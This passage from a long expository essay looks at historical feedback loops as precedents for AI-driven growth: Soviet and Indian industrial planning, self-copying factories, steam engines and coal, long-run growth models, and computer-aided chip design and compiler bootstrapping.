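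The Soviet economist Grigory Feldman analyzed the same choice for a whole economy in a 1928 paper for the state planning agency. The Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis independently reached a similar model in 1953. Both divided industry into a part that makes capital goods, such as machines and steel, and a part that makes consumer goods. The planner decides what share *λ* of new capital goods to use for making more capital goods. If each unit of investment adds *β* units of output a year, the output of capital goods grows at the rate *λβ*, which is equivalent to *sa* without wear.

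Consumption grows more slowly at first when *λ* is high. If *β* is the same in both parts, *I*₀ is the initial yearly output of capital goods and *t* is the time in years, then consumption rises above its starting level by

*I*₀ × (1 − *λ*)/*λ* × (e^(*λβt*) − 1).

Suppose *β* is 0.2. If a planner puts a third of investment back into capital goods, the output of capital goods grows by 6.7 per cent a year, compared with 13.3 per cent if the planner puts in two thirds. People consume less under the second plan for the first sixteen and a half years, then more, and the gap keeps widening.

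The Soviet government did not follow Feldman's equations closely, but it did put heavy industry first. Official figures show the country making about 2,000 metal-cutting machine tools in 1928 and about 58,000 in 1940, a doubling every two and a half years. The country also imported a lot of machinery, so the feedback loop was far from closed. The state paid for the imports partly with grain taken from the countryside, and millions of people died in the famine of 1932–33. The economic historian Robert Allen argued in *Farm to Factory* (2003) that favouring heavy industry sped up Soviet growth, and that consumption per head was rising by the late 1930s. Other economists think the country could have grown as fast without Stalin's policies.

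India based its second five-year plan, for 1956–61, on Mahalanobis's work. National income grew by about 4 per cent a year, a little less than the planners had intended. The model treated the country as a closed economy that had to make its own capital goods, but the new steelworks and machine factories needed foreign equipment first, and by 1957 India was short of foreign currency to buy it. Industry still grew quickly until the mid-1960s. Then, after wars and droughts, the government cut its investment and ordered less machinery, which left makers of heavy machinery with far more capacity than orders, as American toolmakers had been in 1908.

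### Copying without people

In every case so far, people ran the machines. A factory that could copy itself without people would not be limited by the shortage of trained workers, and engineers have been asking since the 1940s what such a factory would need.

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the report of a 1980 NASA summer study, proposed landing a self-copying "seed" factory of about 100 tonnes on the Moon. Robots would dig up lunar soil, extract metals and other materials, form these into parts and assemble them into more factory, using power from solar cells. The seed would take about a year to make its own equivalent. The designers wanted a high degree of closure, which is the share of its own parts and operations that a self-copying system can supply without outside help. They considered making computer chips on the Moon but thought it might be more practical to send them from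 Earth as "vitamins", items that the factory needed in small amounts and could not make.

Even small imports per factory add up as the factories multiply. If closure is 96 per cent by weight, each new 100-tonne factory needs 4 tonnes from Earth. After ten doublings, the 1,023 new factories have needed about 4,100 tonnes. After twenty doublings, the total is over 4 million tonnes. If rockets can deliver only 40 tonnes a year, the colony can add only ten factories a year, however many it already has, so its growth is no longer exponential.

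Measuring closure by weight also overstates it. A chip weighs a few grams, but chip plants are among the most expensive and complicated factories in the world. A system could make 99 per cent of itself by weight and still depend on most of the world's industry for the rest.

RepRap, a 3D printer that the engineer Adrian Bowyer began developing at the University of Bath in 2005, illustrates partial closure. It builds objects from layers of melted plastic, and in 2008 one printed all the plastic parts for another, about half of the printer's parts, not counting nuts and bolts. A person had to buy the motors, electronics and steel rods and put everything together. The design spread quickly because hobbyists were happy to do this work.

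RepRap makes parts but cannot assemble them. FANUC, a Japanese robot maker, has used robots to assemble new robots at a factory near Mount Fuji since 2001. They assemble about fifty a day and can work unsupervised for up to a month, but the factory needs a steady supply of parts and materials from elsewhere.

### Feynman's Autofac

The engineer Carl Feynman has proposed a small machine that would do both. His Autofac is a metal box a metre across, containing robot arms and machine tools about a fifth of normal size. AI software in a distant data centre would control it and ask a person for help when it got stuck. The owner would feed in about 60 kilograms of steel castings, electronics and other supplies, and the box would build a second box beside itself.

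Feynman estimates the copying time from the work of human machinists. He reckons that one machinist would need about a year to make all the machines in a machine shop. Machines a fifth of the size should take a fifth of the time. The Autofac never sleeps, which makes it four times faster, but he expects it to be clumsy and so doubles the answer:

1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 1/10 of a year,

or about five weeks. Ten doublings a year would turn one Autofac into about a thousand after a year and a billion after three.

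The estimate's accuracy depends on its factors. If the robots took eight times as long as a machinist instead of twice as long, copying would take about five months, and there would be six Autofacs after a year instead of a thousand. A job that a machinist does without thinking, such as pulling a tangle of steel shavings off a cutter, could slow the robots that much if the software handled it badly.

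By weight, an Autofac would be 92 per cent steel, 6 per cent lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2 per cent everything else, including the electronics. The first ones would not make their own steel, and none would make its own chips. Feynman's plan is for groups of Autofacs to build windmills and steelworks later, after which people would supply only about a kilogram of parts per copy. A billion copies would then need a million tonnes of these parts and, at 3 kilowatts each, would draw 3 terawatts of electricity, nearly as much as the world uses now.

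Higher closure can also mean slower work. Feynman would have the Autofac make its cutters from high-speed steel, which it can machine while soft, then harden, and sharpen or recut when worn. Most machine shops buy faster carbide cutters, which an Autofac could not make. Choosing steel therefore raises the share of itself that the machine can supply but lowers *a* in the formula. Manufacturers have faced thousands of such choices and have usually bought the better part from a specialist, so a self-sufficient box would have trouble competing with them on cost. Loss of accuracy from copy to copy is less of a worry, since the averaging and comparing methods of Ramsden and Whitworth could restore accuracy in each generation.

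### How fast could an automated industry double?

A whole industrial system avoids the closure problem that a small self-copying machine faces, because it already contains mines, steelworks and chip factories. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that if AI and robots replaced human labour throughout such a system, it could copy itself about once a year with today's physical technology. They think much smaller, molecular-scale machines might eventually copy themselves in days or weeks.

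The growth formula gives a rough check on the first figure. In rich countries, buildings and equipment are worth about three times what the economy produces in a year, so *a* is about a third. If the automated system reinvested all its output and lost 5 per cent of its capital a year to wear, it would grow by 28 per cent a year and double every two and a half years. To double in one year, it would need an *a* of about 0.74. Running for longer hours could provide some of the increase, since many factories stand idle at night, but less in steelworks, power stations and chip factories, which already run day and night. Leaving out houses, shops and other capital that machines do not need could also raise *a*.

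Construction time is a more serious difficulty. The formula treats each new machine as if it started work at once, but a large factory may take years to build and equip. If the delay is *L* years, the growth rate has to satisfy

*g* = *sa* × e^(−*gL*) − *d*.

A system that would double in exactly one year with no delay doubles only about every two years and one month with a delay of two years, which is fairly typical for a chip factory. Making machines more productive helps less than one might expect, because new machines sit idle for so long while the rest of the factory is finished. Davidson and Hadshar's estimate therefore holds only if automated builders finish factories much faster than people do now, or concentrate on kinds that are quick to build.

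Some inputs would also be slower to expand than others, and a system that needs all of them can grow only as fast as the slowest. Wartime planners saw a mild version of this. According to TIME, the weapons American forces were using in 1942 came from plants that had opened in 1941, with machine tools ordered late in 1940. Those plants could draw on mines, railways and power stations that had spare capacity after the Depression. An industry doubling every year would use up that spare capacity almost immediately, and would then have to double its copper mines and electricity supply every year as well.

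## Did coal, iron and steam engines speed one another up?

Slower growth in mining and power supply might hold back a self-copying industry. In eighteenth-century Britain, mining and machine building helped each other grow. Steam engines pumped water out of coal mines, so miners could dig deeper. Ironmasters used the coal to smelt iron, and engine builders used the iron to make more engines. Railways later burned coal, ran on iron and carried both. This feedback loop took more than a century to form, however, and steam added very little to British economic growth before about 1830.

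### How the loop formed

Thomas Newcomen built the first successful steam pump in 1712. Steam filled a cylinder below a piston, a jet of cold water condensed it, and air pressure pushed the piston down, which raised the pump rods. Fresh steam then had to reheat the cylinder before the next stroke, which wasted a lot of fuel. The waste mattered little at a coal mine, but the copper and tin mines of Cornwall had to bring their coal from Wales by sea. Nuvolari (2001), in *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*, says the expense kept the engine from spreading widely there. Pole's *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine* (1844) reports that when the government refunded the tax on coal used to drain mines, Cornish mines installed many of these engines and reopened workings they had abandoned.

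Ironmasters started using coal without the help of Newcomen's engine. Abraham Darby smelted iron with coke, which is coal baked to drive off impurities, at Coalbrookdale in Shropshire in 1709. Most other ironmasters kept using charcoal for another forty years or more.

In 1769 James Watt patented an engine that condensed its steam in a separate vessel, so the cylinder could stay hot. He still needed accurate cylinders, which Wilkinson's boring mill could make from 1774. Watt's first two commercial engines started work in 1776, one draining a colliery and the other blowing air into Wilkinson's blast furnace.

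| Link | First example | Years after Newcomen's engine |
|---|---|---|
| Coke smelts iron | 1709 | 3 before |
| A steam engine drains a mine | 1712 | 0 |
| Accurate boring makes a better engine possible | 1776 | 64 |
| A Watt engine blows a blast furnace | 1776 | 64 |
| A major steam railway opens, from Liverpool to Manchester | 1830 | 118 |
| Ships cross the Atlantic under continuous steam power | 1838 | 126 |

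Even in 1776 the loop depended heavily on water power, which drove Darby's bellows and Wilkinson's boring mill. It was much stronger by 1865, when the economist William Stanley Jevons estimated in *The Coal Question* that iron-making took nearly a third of Britain's coal. The Dowlais ironworks in Wales had steam engines totalling 7,308 horsepower. Steamships also carried the coal. One delivered 62,842 tons to London in a year with a crew of 21, a job that would have taken sixteen sailing ships and 144 men.

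### The Cornish engine reports

Engineers rated a pumping engine by its *duty*, the number of pounds of water it could raise one foot for each bushel (84 pounds) of coal. Ordinary Newcomen engines had a duty of about 5.6 million in 1769, and John Smeaton built one that reached 9.45 million in 1772. Watt's engines more than doubled that figure. In 1798 Watt inspected one in Cornwall with a duty of 27 million, called it perfect, and said no one should expect further improvement.

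For a while he seemed to be right. Pole gives an average duty of 19.6 million for seventeen Watt engines in Cornwall in 1793, and the average there was still only 19.3 million in 1812. Watt's patent had expired in 1800, and the mine owners, who no longer had to pay royalties, had neglected their engines.

In 1811 a group of mine managers decided to publish a monthly report on the engines. They appointed Joel Lean, one of the managers, to record each engine's duty, its design and how its operators ran it. His sons continued the work after he died.

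| Year | Engines reported | Average duty (millions) | Duty of the best engine (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1813 | 29 | 19.5 | 26.4 |
| 1818 | 36 | 25.4 | 39.3 |
| 1823 | 52 | 28.2 | 42.1 |
| 1828 | 57 | 37.1 | 76.8 |
| 1833 | 56 | 46.6 | 84.3 |
| 1838 | 61 | 48.7 | 84.2 |

At a mine 500 feet deep, a bushel of coal could raise about 17 tons of water in 1813 and 43 tons in 1838. Average duty, the work an engine did per bushel of coal, grew by 3.7 per cent a year, doubling in about 19 years. The duty of the best engine doubled in about 15 years.

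Some engineers elsewhere refused to believe these figures. In 1838 G. H. Palmer, quoted in Nuvolari's *Data for engineering design*, calculated from the then accepted but mistaken theory of heat that no steam engine could have a duty above 44 million. That year a London waterworks bought a second-hand Cornish engine on condition that it reach 90 million over twelve months. In a test it reached 90.8 million, compared with 40 million for a Boulton and Watt engine.

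Most of the gain came from using steam at high pressure. The engine let in steam for only the first part of the stroke, then closed the valve. The steam inside expanded and kept pushing the piston without using more coal. Richard Trevithick built the first engine of this kind in Cornwall in about 1812 and did not patent it. Other engineers raised the pressure, enlarged the boilers, insulated the hot parts and improved the valves. The changes were so gradual that Pole found it hard to say who had made them.

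Nuvolari argues that the reports sped up this work because nobody yet understood why high pressure saved fuel. Engineers had to learn by comparing engines, and the reports let each of them learn from dozens instead of a few. Investors and engineers also had reasons to share results. Investors usually held shares in several mines, so they gained when engines improved across the district. The mines hired engineers one job at a time, and good figures in the reports advertised their skill. People in Cornwall also remembered how Boulton and Watt had used their patent to stop local engineers from developing rival engines. Nuvolari finds that Cornish engineers took out 9.4 per cent of British steam engine patents up to 1812 but only 0.9 per cent from 1813 to 1852, when they led the world in pumping engines.

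It is hard to know how much of the improvement came from sharing, since high-pressure engines arrived in Cornwall at almost the same time as the reports. An old Boulton and Watt engine at Stray Park provides a partial check. Its duty was 16 million when the reports began and doubled to 32 million within about three years. Some of that gain was probably a recovery from neglect, but the new figure was well above anything Watt had achieved.

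The improvement did not keep accelerating. Average duty rose fastest in the late 1820s, and Nuvolari dates the start of diminishing returns to about 1846. The feedback loop also depended mainly on published records of how each pump performed, which helped people build better pumps, since the machines themselves were of little use in building the next ones.

### Jevons on saving coal

In the 1860s, Jevons thought that more efficient engines and furnaces would use up Britain's coal faster, though many people hoped they would make it last longer. He pointed out that the total coal used in an industry is the number of works multiplied by the average amount each one burns. If ironmasters find a way to use less coal per ton of iron, their profits rise and attract new investment. More furnaces open, the price of iron falls, and people buy more of it. The extra furnaces can eventually burn more coal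 than the new method saves.

Whether they do depends on the *elasticity* of demand, which here means the percentage rise in sales caused by a one per cent cut in price. Call it *ε*, and let *c* be coal's share of the cost of making iron. If ironmasters use one per cent less coal per ton and pass on the saving, the price falls by *c* per cent and sales rise by *cε* per cent. Total coal use therefore changes by about

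*cε* − 1 per cent.

Suppose coal is half the cost and the elasticity is 3. Using one per cent less coal per ton then raises total coal use by half a per cent. If the elasticity is only 1, total use falls by half a per cent, so Jevons's result is not inevitable. Jevons himself made an exception for household fires, where he thought most of the coal saved would stay in the ground.

His best example was Scottish iron. Ironmasters there had begun heating the air before blowing it into the furnace, which cut the coal they needed per ton of iron to less than a third. Their total coal consumption rose tenfold, so they must have been making about thirty times as much iron. Cheaper iron was surely part of the reason for the increase, but Britain was also building railways, which would have needed some of that iron anyway.

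Steam engines followed the same pattern. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2004) reports that a Watt engine burned about 12.5 pounds of coal per horsepower per hour, and an early twentieth-century engine about 2 pounds. Britain's steam horsepower grew from 165,000 in 1830 to 9.66 million in 1907. If the engines ran for equal hours, they burned about nine times as much coal in 1907 as in 1830.

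Jevons expected coal savings to become harder to find. He cited an 1854 estimate that even a theoretically perfect steam engine, working at the usual temperatures, would need 1.86 pounds of coal per horsepower per hour. By 1914 the best marine engines needed only 1.25 pounds, because engineers had raised the pressure and with it the temperature.

### How much steam added to growth

Crafts estimated how much steam contributed each year to the growth of output per worker in Britain. His method adds the effect of giving each worker more steam power to the effect of making that power cheaper. His figures for factory and mine engines from 1870 to 1910 show how it works. Steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 per cent a year, and the engines earned 2.2 per cent of national income, so the extra power contributed

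3.9 × 0.022 ≈ 0.09 per cent a year.

In constant prices, the yearly cost of one horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0. Across 9.66 million horsepower, this saved about £38 million, or 1.84 per cent of national income. Spread over forty years, the saving adds about 0.05 per cent a year, bringing the total to 0.14 per cent. Crafts made similar estimates for railways and steamships.

| Period | Engines in mines and factories | Railways | Steamships | Total (percentage points a year) |
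|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

Steam had its greatest effect about eighty years after Watt's patent and almost 140 years after Newcomen's engine. Crafts's growth figures imply that output per worker was then rising by a little over one per cent a year, so steam supplied roughly a third of that growth. Steam's contribution never reached the 0.68 percentage points a year that computers and communications equipment added in the United States between 1974 and 1990. The estimates leave out indirect benefits, such as letting factories gather in cities. Crafts thinks these were also larger after 1850. If so, including them would strengthen his conclusion that steam's main effect came late.

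Competition from water wheels was one reason for the delay. Steam did not match water's total horsepower in Britain until 1830. In a Lancashire cotton mill, a horsepower of steam cost £20.4 a year in both 1800 and 1830, even though the average duty of Cornish engines had more than doubled by 1830. Cornwall had only 5 to 10 per cent of Britain's steam power, and its engines did not suit the mills, which needed smooth motion. *'Glorious Times'* (MacLeod and Nuvolari, 2009) adds that the first wave of factory machinery ran on muscle and water, so manufacturers could mechanise without waiting for steam.

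Cheap coal also slowed improvements to engines. Lancashire mills had coal nearby and little reason to save it, so engineers made the fastest progress in Cornwall, where coal was expensive. This weakened the loop, because the more engines helped to supply coal, the less their owners stood to gain from better engines.

At the prices the engine maker Benjamin Hick charged in 1841, a 40-horsepower high-pressure engine cost about 18 shillings more a year per horsepower than a low-pressure one, including interest and wear. Over 3,800 working hours it saved about 15 tons of coal per horsepower. Anyone buying a new engine therefore saved money by choosing high pressure if coal cost more than about 1.2 shillings a ton, which it did almost everywhere. But a mill owner with a working low-pressure engine had to weigh the full cost of a new one against the coal saved, so replacing it saved money only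 if coal cost more than about 6.5 shillings a ton.

Steamships took even longer, because their coal filled space needed for cargo. As late as 1870 they could not profitably make voyages of more than about 3,500 miles. By the 1890s better engines and lighter steel hulls had made it worthwhile to steam from Britain to the Far East.

### Was the Industrial Revolution a lasting jump in growth?

The Industrial Revolution was important even though steam contributed little to it early on. British output grew by 0.6 per cent a year in 1760–80, 1.7 per cent in 1780–1831 and 2.4 per cent in 1831–73, and was still growing by 2.1 per cent at the end of the century. The growth rate had risen permanently, or at least for a very long time. In *The Contribution of Economic History to the study of Innovation*, Mokyr (2008) attributes this rise to a change in how Europeans studied nature and applied what they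 learned, rather than to the growing use of coal.

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (2000) sees the Industrial Revolution as one of a few jumps in the world economy's growth rate. He fitted curves to estimates of world output going back two million years. In the version he prefers, output doubled every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 909 years under farming, and every 6.3 years under industry. Output therefore grew more than a hundred times faster under farming than under hunting, and more than a hundred times faster again under industry. If another jump of similar size followed, the world economy would double about every two weeks.

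That forecast depends on very few cases. Hanson has three modes, so only two jumps, plus a comparison with the much slower growth of animal brains before humans appeared. His industrial mode is also faster than any growth yet observed. The world economy was doubling about every 15 years when he wrote, which he explained by saying that the change from farming to industry was only half complete.

Other researchers see one continuous acceleration instead of separate jumps. More people have more ideas, and since everyone can use an idea once someone has had it, more ideas let the world feed more people. The economist Michael Kremer developed this argument in 1993. In its simplest form, the growth rate of the population *P* is proportional to the population itself, so that

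d*P*/d*t* = *aP*².

Going from *P* to 2*P* then takes 1/(2*aP*). Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, because *P* is twice as large when it starts. The doubling times add up to a finite total, so the equation predicts an infinite population on a definite date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve and put the date at 13 November 2026. The population on that date was a little over eight billion.

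Until recently, history fitted the pattern of accelerating growth fairly well. The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long world output took to double, starting from AD 1: about 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. But the doubling that ended in 1995 took 20 years, and the next has taken longer. Kremer's loop had broken because richer families chose to have fewer children. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that this might change if machines could do the work of people, but finds it unclear whether forecasters should give more weight to the long acceleration or the recent slowdown. The slowdown is also evidence against Hanson's 6.3-year doubling time.

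Hanson reports that his separate modes fit the data better, with an average error of 1.7 per cent, against 10 per cent for the best continuously accelerating curve. But his curve has more adjustable numbers, so it ought to fit better even if history had no distinct modes. Mokyr's work suggests a different objection to Kremer. Southern and eastern Asia had many highly skilled craftsmen for centuries without an industrial revolution, so the number of people who might have ideas cannot be the whole explanation.

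Both theories also rely on data that are partly guesswork. Nobody measured world output in ancient times, so economists estimated it from population by assuming a simple relation between how fast a population grew and how much each person had to live on. Because the early output figures come mostly from population figures, they cannot independently confirm that more people led to more output. For the time before 10,000 BC, Hanson replaced three older population estimates with two newer ones based largely on genetics.

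In a discussion of Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, a researcher who had published a model of this kind conceded that the data were so bad that advanced mathematics might add little to an ordinary argument. Suppose, for example, that estimates show world output doubling between AD 1 and AD 1000. If the true figure for AD 1 was twice the estimate, output did not grow over that period, whereas if it was half the estimate, output doubled every five hundred years.

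## Did computers that help design computers improve faster and faster?

Computer chips improved enormously, but at a fairly steady rate, and each generation took more design work than the last. Chips are the precedent closest to AI, because engineers have long designed each generation on computers built from earlier ones. The data on chips are also much better than the data on ancient economies. Since the early 1970s, chipmakers have published the number of transistors, the tiny switches that do a chip's work, in most of their products.

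### Where computers enter the making of a chip

Intel's 4004 of 1971, the first microprocessor on general sale, had 2,300 transistors. Draughtsmen drew its layout by hand, greatly enlarged, and cut the pattern into sheets of red film. Intel photographed the sheets at reduced size to make masks, the plates through which light prints a circuit onto silicon. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80 billion transistors. A draughtsman who drew one transistor a minute without stopping would need about 150,000 years to draw them all. Copying repeated blocks would save much of that time, but he would still have to connect them.

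Engineers now write code that describes what each part of a circuit should do, and software does most of the drawing. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design* sets out the usual steps. One program turns the code into logic gates, which are small groups of transistors that combine signals. Others place the gates on the chip and route wires between them. Engineers then check that signals arrive on time, the circuit works and a factory can make it. They repeat each stage several times to balance speed, power and area before *tape-out*, when they send the finished design for manufacture.

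Placement is hard because there are so many possible arrangements. A hundred blocks can fill a hundred positions in 100! ways, a number with 158 digits. Placement programs try a tiny fraction of these and score each one, often by its total wire length. They can estimate this length quickly by drawing the smallest rectangle around each group of points that a wire must join, then adding up the widths and heights of all the rectangles.

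Before simulation, engineers tested a circuit by building it from separate components, which behave differently from microscopic ones packed together on silicon. SPICE, a simulator that the University of California, Berkeley, released in 1973, uses the rule that the currents flowing into any junction must add up to zero. The program starts from a guess at the voltage at every junction, calculates how far the currents are from balancing, and adjusts the voltages until the currents balance. It then moves the simulation forward a tiny fraction of a second and repeats the process. For a circuit with a thousand junctions, 10,000 time steps and four rounds of adjustment per step, the computer must solve a thousand equations 40,000 times.

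Even a computer can't always check a design by trying every case. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion a second would take about 10²² years. Programs that check designs therefore either prove by logic that the circuit matches its description or test a well-chosen sample of inputs. Mistakes that get through are expensive. In 1994 users learned that Intel's Pentium chip sometimes divided wrongly because a table inside it lacked five entries, and replacing the chips cost Intel $475 million.

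Masks need correcting because light blurs small shapes. From the early 2000s until about 2019, the most advanced factories printed with light that had a wavelength of 193 nanometres. The best of these machines had lenses with a light-gathering power of 1.35, so the narrowest evenly spaced lines they could print in one exposure were

0.25 × 193 / 1.35 ≈ 36 nanometres wide.

Near this limit, corners come out rounded and lines too short. Software compensates by distorting the mask. It divides the outline of each shape into short segments, calculates what they would print, and moves each segment to counteract the error. Suppose a line would print 10 nanometres short. Lengthening it by 10 nanometres on the mask may still leave it 3 short, because the image also depends on the neighbouring shapes, which the software is moving too. The software therefore repeats the calculation until billions of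 segments print close enough to the intended design.

In the factory, a modern chip goes through roughly a thousand steps. If each succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time and a single failure ruins the chip, only

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37 per cent

of the chips will work. At 99.99 per cent per step, about 90 per cent will. Computers help factories reach such reliability by measuring wafers (the discs of silicon that hold the chips) and adjusting the machines for the next ones. They also line up each layer of the circuit with the layer below to within a few nanometres.

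Engineers still lay out some small circuits by hand. But without computers, no number of people could simulate an H100, prove that its arithmetic is right, correct its masks or align its layers.

### Fifty years of doubling

The chips in this table span the period from hand-drawn layouts to AI. The last two columns give the average doubling time since the chip in the row above.

| Chip | Year | Transistors | Transistors per mm² | Years to double number | Years to double density |
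|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 4004 | 1971 | 2,300 | 190 | – | – |
| Intel 486 | 1989 | 1.2 million | 6,900 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Intel Pentium 4 | 2000 | 42 million | 190,000 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Intel Xeon E7 | 2011 | 2.6 billion | 5.1 million | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 80 billion | 98 million | 2.2 | 2.6 |

The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years throughout, a pattern known as Moore's law. This is close to what Gordon Moore, a founder of Intel, forecast in 1975, when he revised his 1965 prediction that the number would double every year.

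Density, the number of transistors in a given area, is a better measure of manufacturing skill than the total number of transistors, since a company can also add transistors by making a bigger chip. The H100 has almost 70 times the area of the 4004. Density grew faster after 1989 than before, and then its growth slowed slightly. Some of the apparent speed-up comes from the choice of chips, because later processors contain more memory, whose transistors are packed tightly. Even if all of the speed-up was real, it happened only once in half a century, while design software improved almost continuously.

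After about 2004, new chips also did less to speed up existing design programs. Until then, each generation ran at a much higher clock speed (the number of basic steps per second), so the programs ran faster without any changes. Then heat limited further increases in clock speed. Intel was selling a processor that ran at 3.8 billion steps a second in 2004, and the fastest desktop processors twenty years later ran at about 6 billion. Later gains came mostly from putting more processors on each chip, which helps only if programmers can divide the work among them.

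The feedback loop still mattered. If engineers had kept to the methods of 1971, transistor counts would have stopped growing long before they reached a million per chip. Computers allowed the counts to keep doubling even as each doubling became harder to achieve.

### The design productivity gap

Chips grew more complicated faster than designers grew more productive. In the late 1990s Sematech, a research consortium of American chipmakers, estimated that the number of logic transistors on a chip was growing by 58 per cent a year, while the number that one designer could handle was growing by 21 per cent. Engineers called the difference the design productivity gap. After *t* years at these rates, the work needed to design a chip, in designer-years, would have grown by a factor of

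(1.58 / 1.21)*ᵗ*.

After ten years, the chip would have 97 times as many transistors, but each designer could handle only 6.7 times as many, so the chip would need about 14 times as many designers.

Companies hired more designers, but they also found ways to design less of each chip. They reused blocks from earlier products, bought finished processor designs from firms such as Arm, and filled much of the extra space with memory, which repeats one small cell millions of times. A transistor in memory therefore takes far less design work than one in a control circuit, a difference that Sematech's averages don't show.

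Designers' productivity still grew very fast, at 21 per cent a year. At that rate, they would have needed only 24 years to improve by a factor of 100, while machine tools took about a century to cut the time to machine a part by the same factor. But the design problem grew even faster, so each doubling took more work, and the loop fails Sunehag's test for recursive gain. Design was only part of the effort behind Moore's law, and the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues later found that keeping up the law took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

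### Naam's example of Intel

Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, quotes at length a 2010 essay by Naam, who used Intel to argue that self-improvement need not accelerate without limit. Naam counted large teams of people and computers as superhuman intelligences that already exist. Intel's engineers used computers containing its faster chips, so they could run more detailed simulations, leave more of the work to software, and design still faster chips. Yet Intel's growth slowed as the company got bigger. Naam concluded that positive feedback loops are very powerful but that negative ones usually arise to restrain them.

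Slowing growth in a company's sales is weak evidence about its technology. Intel's chips improved for decades, and they could have kept improving even if the company ran out of new customers. The steady doubling of transistor counts supports Naam's conclusion better than Intel's growth does.

Intel also could not keep the benefits of the loop to itself. It sold its fastest processors to anyone, including companies that used them to design competing chips. In the late 2010s TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs, overtook Intel in transistor density. The loop involved toolmakers, chipmakers and customers across the industry, as it had for machine tools.

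Vinding extends the argument to AI. He doubts that human engineers are by far the main obstacle to better machines, and expects that even a million times as many agents writing software would soon run short of hardware and energy. The design productivity gap is some evidence against him, because it shows that designers' time was scarce. Intel, Naam's example, always needed more engineers, so we can't tell from its history what would happen to a chip company that no longer needed any.

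In a 2008 online debate with Yudkowsky, later published as a book, Hanson said that one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first to improve the second. Chains of aid can form circles, and if a circle is short and its links are strong, all the tools in it may improve together very quickly. Hanson thought that such spells of rapid improvement usually end soon. Chip design is such a circle, but its rapid improvement has lasted for more than fifty years, perhaps because new materials and new ways of printing chips kept arriving from outside the circle.

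### Why a compiler stops improving itself

A compiler translates the code that people write into instructions a machine can carry out. Programmers often write a compiler in the same language that it translates, so that it can translate itself. In 1962 Timothy Hart and Michael Levin wrote such a compiler for the language Lisp at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The first working version of such a compiler, like Maudslay's first lead screw, has to be made some other way, usually with an older compiler.

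Suppose programmers write a new optimising compiler, which produces fast programs, but have only an old compiler that produces slow ones.

1. They translate the new compiler's code with the old compiler. This gives compiler 1, which knows all the new tricks but runs slowly, because the old compiler produced its instructions.
2. They translate the same code with compiler 1. This gives compiler 2, which knows the same tricks and runs fast.
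3. They translate the same code with compiler 2. This gives compiler 3, which is identical to compiler 2.

The improvement stops because compilers 1 and 2 follow the same code, so they must produce the same output from the same input, though compiler 2 produces it sooner. Developers build GCC, a widely used free compiler, in these three steps, and if the second and third versions differ, they know there is a bug.

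Yudkowsky used this example in the debate with Hanson, and pointed out an exception. Some compilers could search for so many possible improvements that they run out of time. A faster one would get further in the same time and find more of them. Suppose the first round makes the compiler 20 per cent faster, and each later gain is a fifth of the one before. The compiler's speed, compared with where it started, then approaches

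1 + 0.2 + 0.2² + 0.2³ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.2) = 1.25.

The compiler is 20 per cent faster after one round, 24 per cent after two and 24.8 per cent after three, but never more than 25 per cent. Even this calculation assumes that the improvements a compiler finds grow in proportion to its speed, which Yudkowsky called unrealistic.

To go further, a person has to think of a new kind of optimisation and write it into the code, which has been slow work. In 1998 Todd Proebsting, a researcher at Microsoft, estimated that after 36 years of research, optimisation made programs about four times as fast. That is a doubling every 18 years, or 4 per cent a year, while hardware speed was doubling every couple of years.

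A program that could also invent new methods might avoid this limit. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat tried to build one around 1980. His program, EURISKO, used rules of thumb and had other rules for revising them. For example, it started with a rule to look at extreme cases and arrived at a rule to look at nearly extreme ones. It won a tournament of a space war game and helped with chip design. But each improvement led to fewer new ones, even though Lenat weeded out bad rules, and eventually it stopped improving. Yudkowsky thought EURISKO lacked the abstract insight that lets people skip most possibilities. Lenat thought it lacked everyday knowledge, and spent the next few decades building a vast database of it.

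Yudkowsky guessed that a computer made its user about 10 per cent better at various problems. Hanson thought this was too low, because he found it hard to believe that modern office workers were only 10 per cent more productive than those of 1950. Yudkowsky replied that the relevant gain was the part that went into making better tools, and most office work makes no tools. By that standard, chip design is a much better candidate for recursive self-improvement than office work, because so much of its output goes back into designing chips.

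### Automatic differentiation

AI researchers automated part of their own work with a method called automatic differentiation. Training a neural network requires calculating the *gradient*, which is how the network's error would change if each of its adjustable numbers, of which there may be billions, changed slightly. According to *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, researchers used to derive the gradient by hand for each family of models and then write the code for it, which was slow and easy to get wrong.

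A very small model shows what the software does. Let the model have one adjustable number *w*, and let it predict *wx* when the right answer is *t*. The program calculates the difference *d* = *wx* − *t* and then the error *d*². It then works backwards. A small change in *d* changes the error 2*d* times as much, and a small change in *w* changes *d* by *x* times as much, so the gradient is

2*d* × *x*.

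If *w* is 3, *x* is 2 and *t* is 5, then *d* is 1 and the gradient is 4. Raising *w* by 0.01 therefore adds about 0.04 to the error, so training should lower *w*. A large network involves many more steps, but each is simple and the program keeps a record of them all. A researcher can redesign the network and get the new gradient without doing any algebra.

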